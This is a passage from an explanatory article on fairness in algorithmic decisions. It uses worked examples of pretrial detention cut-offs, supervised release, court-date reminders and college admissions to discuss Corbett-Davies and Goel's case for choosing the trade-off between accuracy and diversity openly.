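| Detain above 50% | 0 | 25 | 46.3 |
| Detain nobody, supervise above 30% | 0 | 0 | 38.8 |

Raising the cut-off halves the gap from 50 points to 25 and leaves 75 fewer people in jail, but results in about 29 more crimes. The disparity gets worse by another measure, because everyone still in jail now belongs to Group 2.

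Supervised release can raise the risk level above which a court should detain people. If supervision prevents half of the crimes that would follow plain release, jail prevents only the other half. A court that would detain people above a 30 per cent risk when the alternative is plain release should then detain them only above 60 per cent, ignoring the cost of supervision. Nobody in this stratum is above 60 per cent, so 25 people from Group 1 and 75 from Group 2 would be supervised instead of jailed. The disparity remains, but supervision is a lighter burden than jail. Real supervision may reduce risk by much less than half, though, and people who break its conditions can be sent back to jail.

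Some evidence supports looking beyond the risk score to reduce disparities. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a risk tool that researchers built to study racial fairness, using the records of more than 175,000 New York City defendants. They concluded that risk tools can perpetuate racial disparities even when they count as unbiased. They also found that courts' usual practice often fails to assess risk accurately or prevent unnecessary detention.

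Help can also lower the risk itself. For *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) redesigned New York City's summons form and texted people reminders of their court dates. Missed appearances for low-level offences fell by 13 to 21 per cent, and courts issued about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years. If missed appearances fell by a fifth in every group, rates of 30 and 20 per cent would become 24 and 16, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8. The study doesn't show that reminders work equally well for every group, and a reminder is much less likely to prevent a violent crime than a missed court date.

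Better data can narrow or widen a disparity. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for extra care. But fuller records would widen the gap in the unemployment example if they revealed more about race.

### Choosing the balance openly

All these measures trade one goal against another. In the longer 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for making the trade directly, using the example of a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. The hypothetical college above can decide how many points of entrance score it would give up to admit one more member of Group 2. The best rule is then to set Group 2's cut-off that many points lower than Group 1's.

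| Value of one more Group 2 student | Cut-off for Group 1 | Cut-off for Group 2 | Group 2 admitted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76 | 76 | 20 | 87.6 |
| 10 points | 78 | 68 | 60 | 87.2 |
| 15 points | 79 | 64 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 20 points | 80 | 60 | 100 | 86.0 |

The neighbourhood rule, which admitted 60 members of Group 2 with an average score of 86.0, is worse on both counts than the rule in the 15-point row. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that many formal definitions of fairness have the same defect. In their admissions example, several popular definitions lead a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than it could have been. This happens in almost every possible population, apart from finely balanced exceptions. One definition, which blocks the effects of race on the decision through its causes and consequences, would require the college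 to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

The hypothetical college always gets its best class by setting one cut-off score per group, however much it values diversity. A definition that imposes further equalities usually forces the college away from those cut-offs, so it rejects some applicants while admitting weaker ones from the same group. Conditional statistical parity would do this too. If family income is the legitimate factor, the best rule that satisfies the definition has a separate cut-off for each group at each income level. The college may then reject a member of Group 2 who scored 70 and admit another who scored 62. Swapping the two would raise the average score without changing the number admitted from either group.

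Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that this approach requires agreement on the value of diversity, and contrast admissions with diabetes screening, where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Their proof requires only that people want more of both goods, not that they agree on an exact figure, so it doesn't determine which row of the table a college should choose. Some people would put the value of diversity at zero. Others think it wrong to set different cut-offs by race however much diversity it adds, and American law now largely forbids it. For them, only the first row is acceptable. A college can still apply the same reasoning to economic or geographic diversity.

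Choosing a fairness rule still means choosing a value, however. At this college, statistical parity means admitting a quarter of each group, which is the 20-point row. Anyone who insists on parity there is valuing one more Group 2 student at 20 points, whether or not they would defend that number. The practical advantage of a fixed rule is that outsiders can check it, whereas a college that chooses its own value can quietly change it every year.
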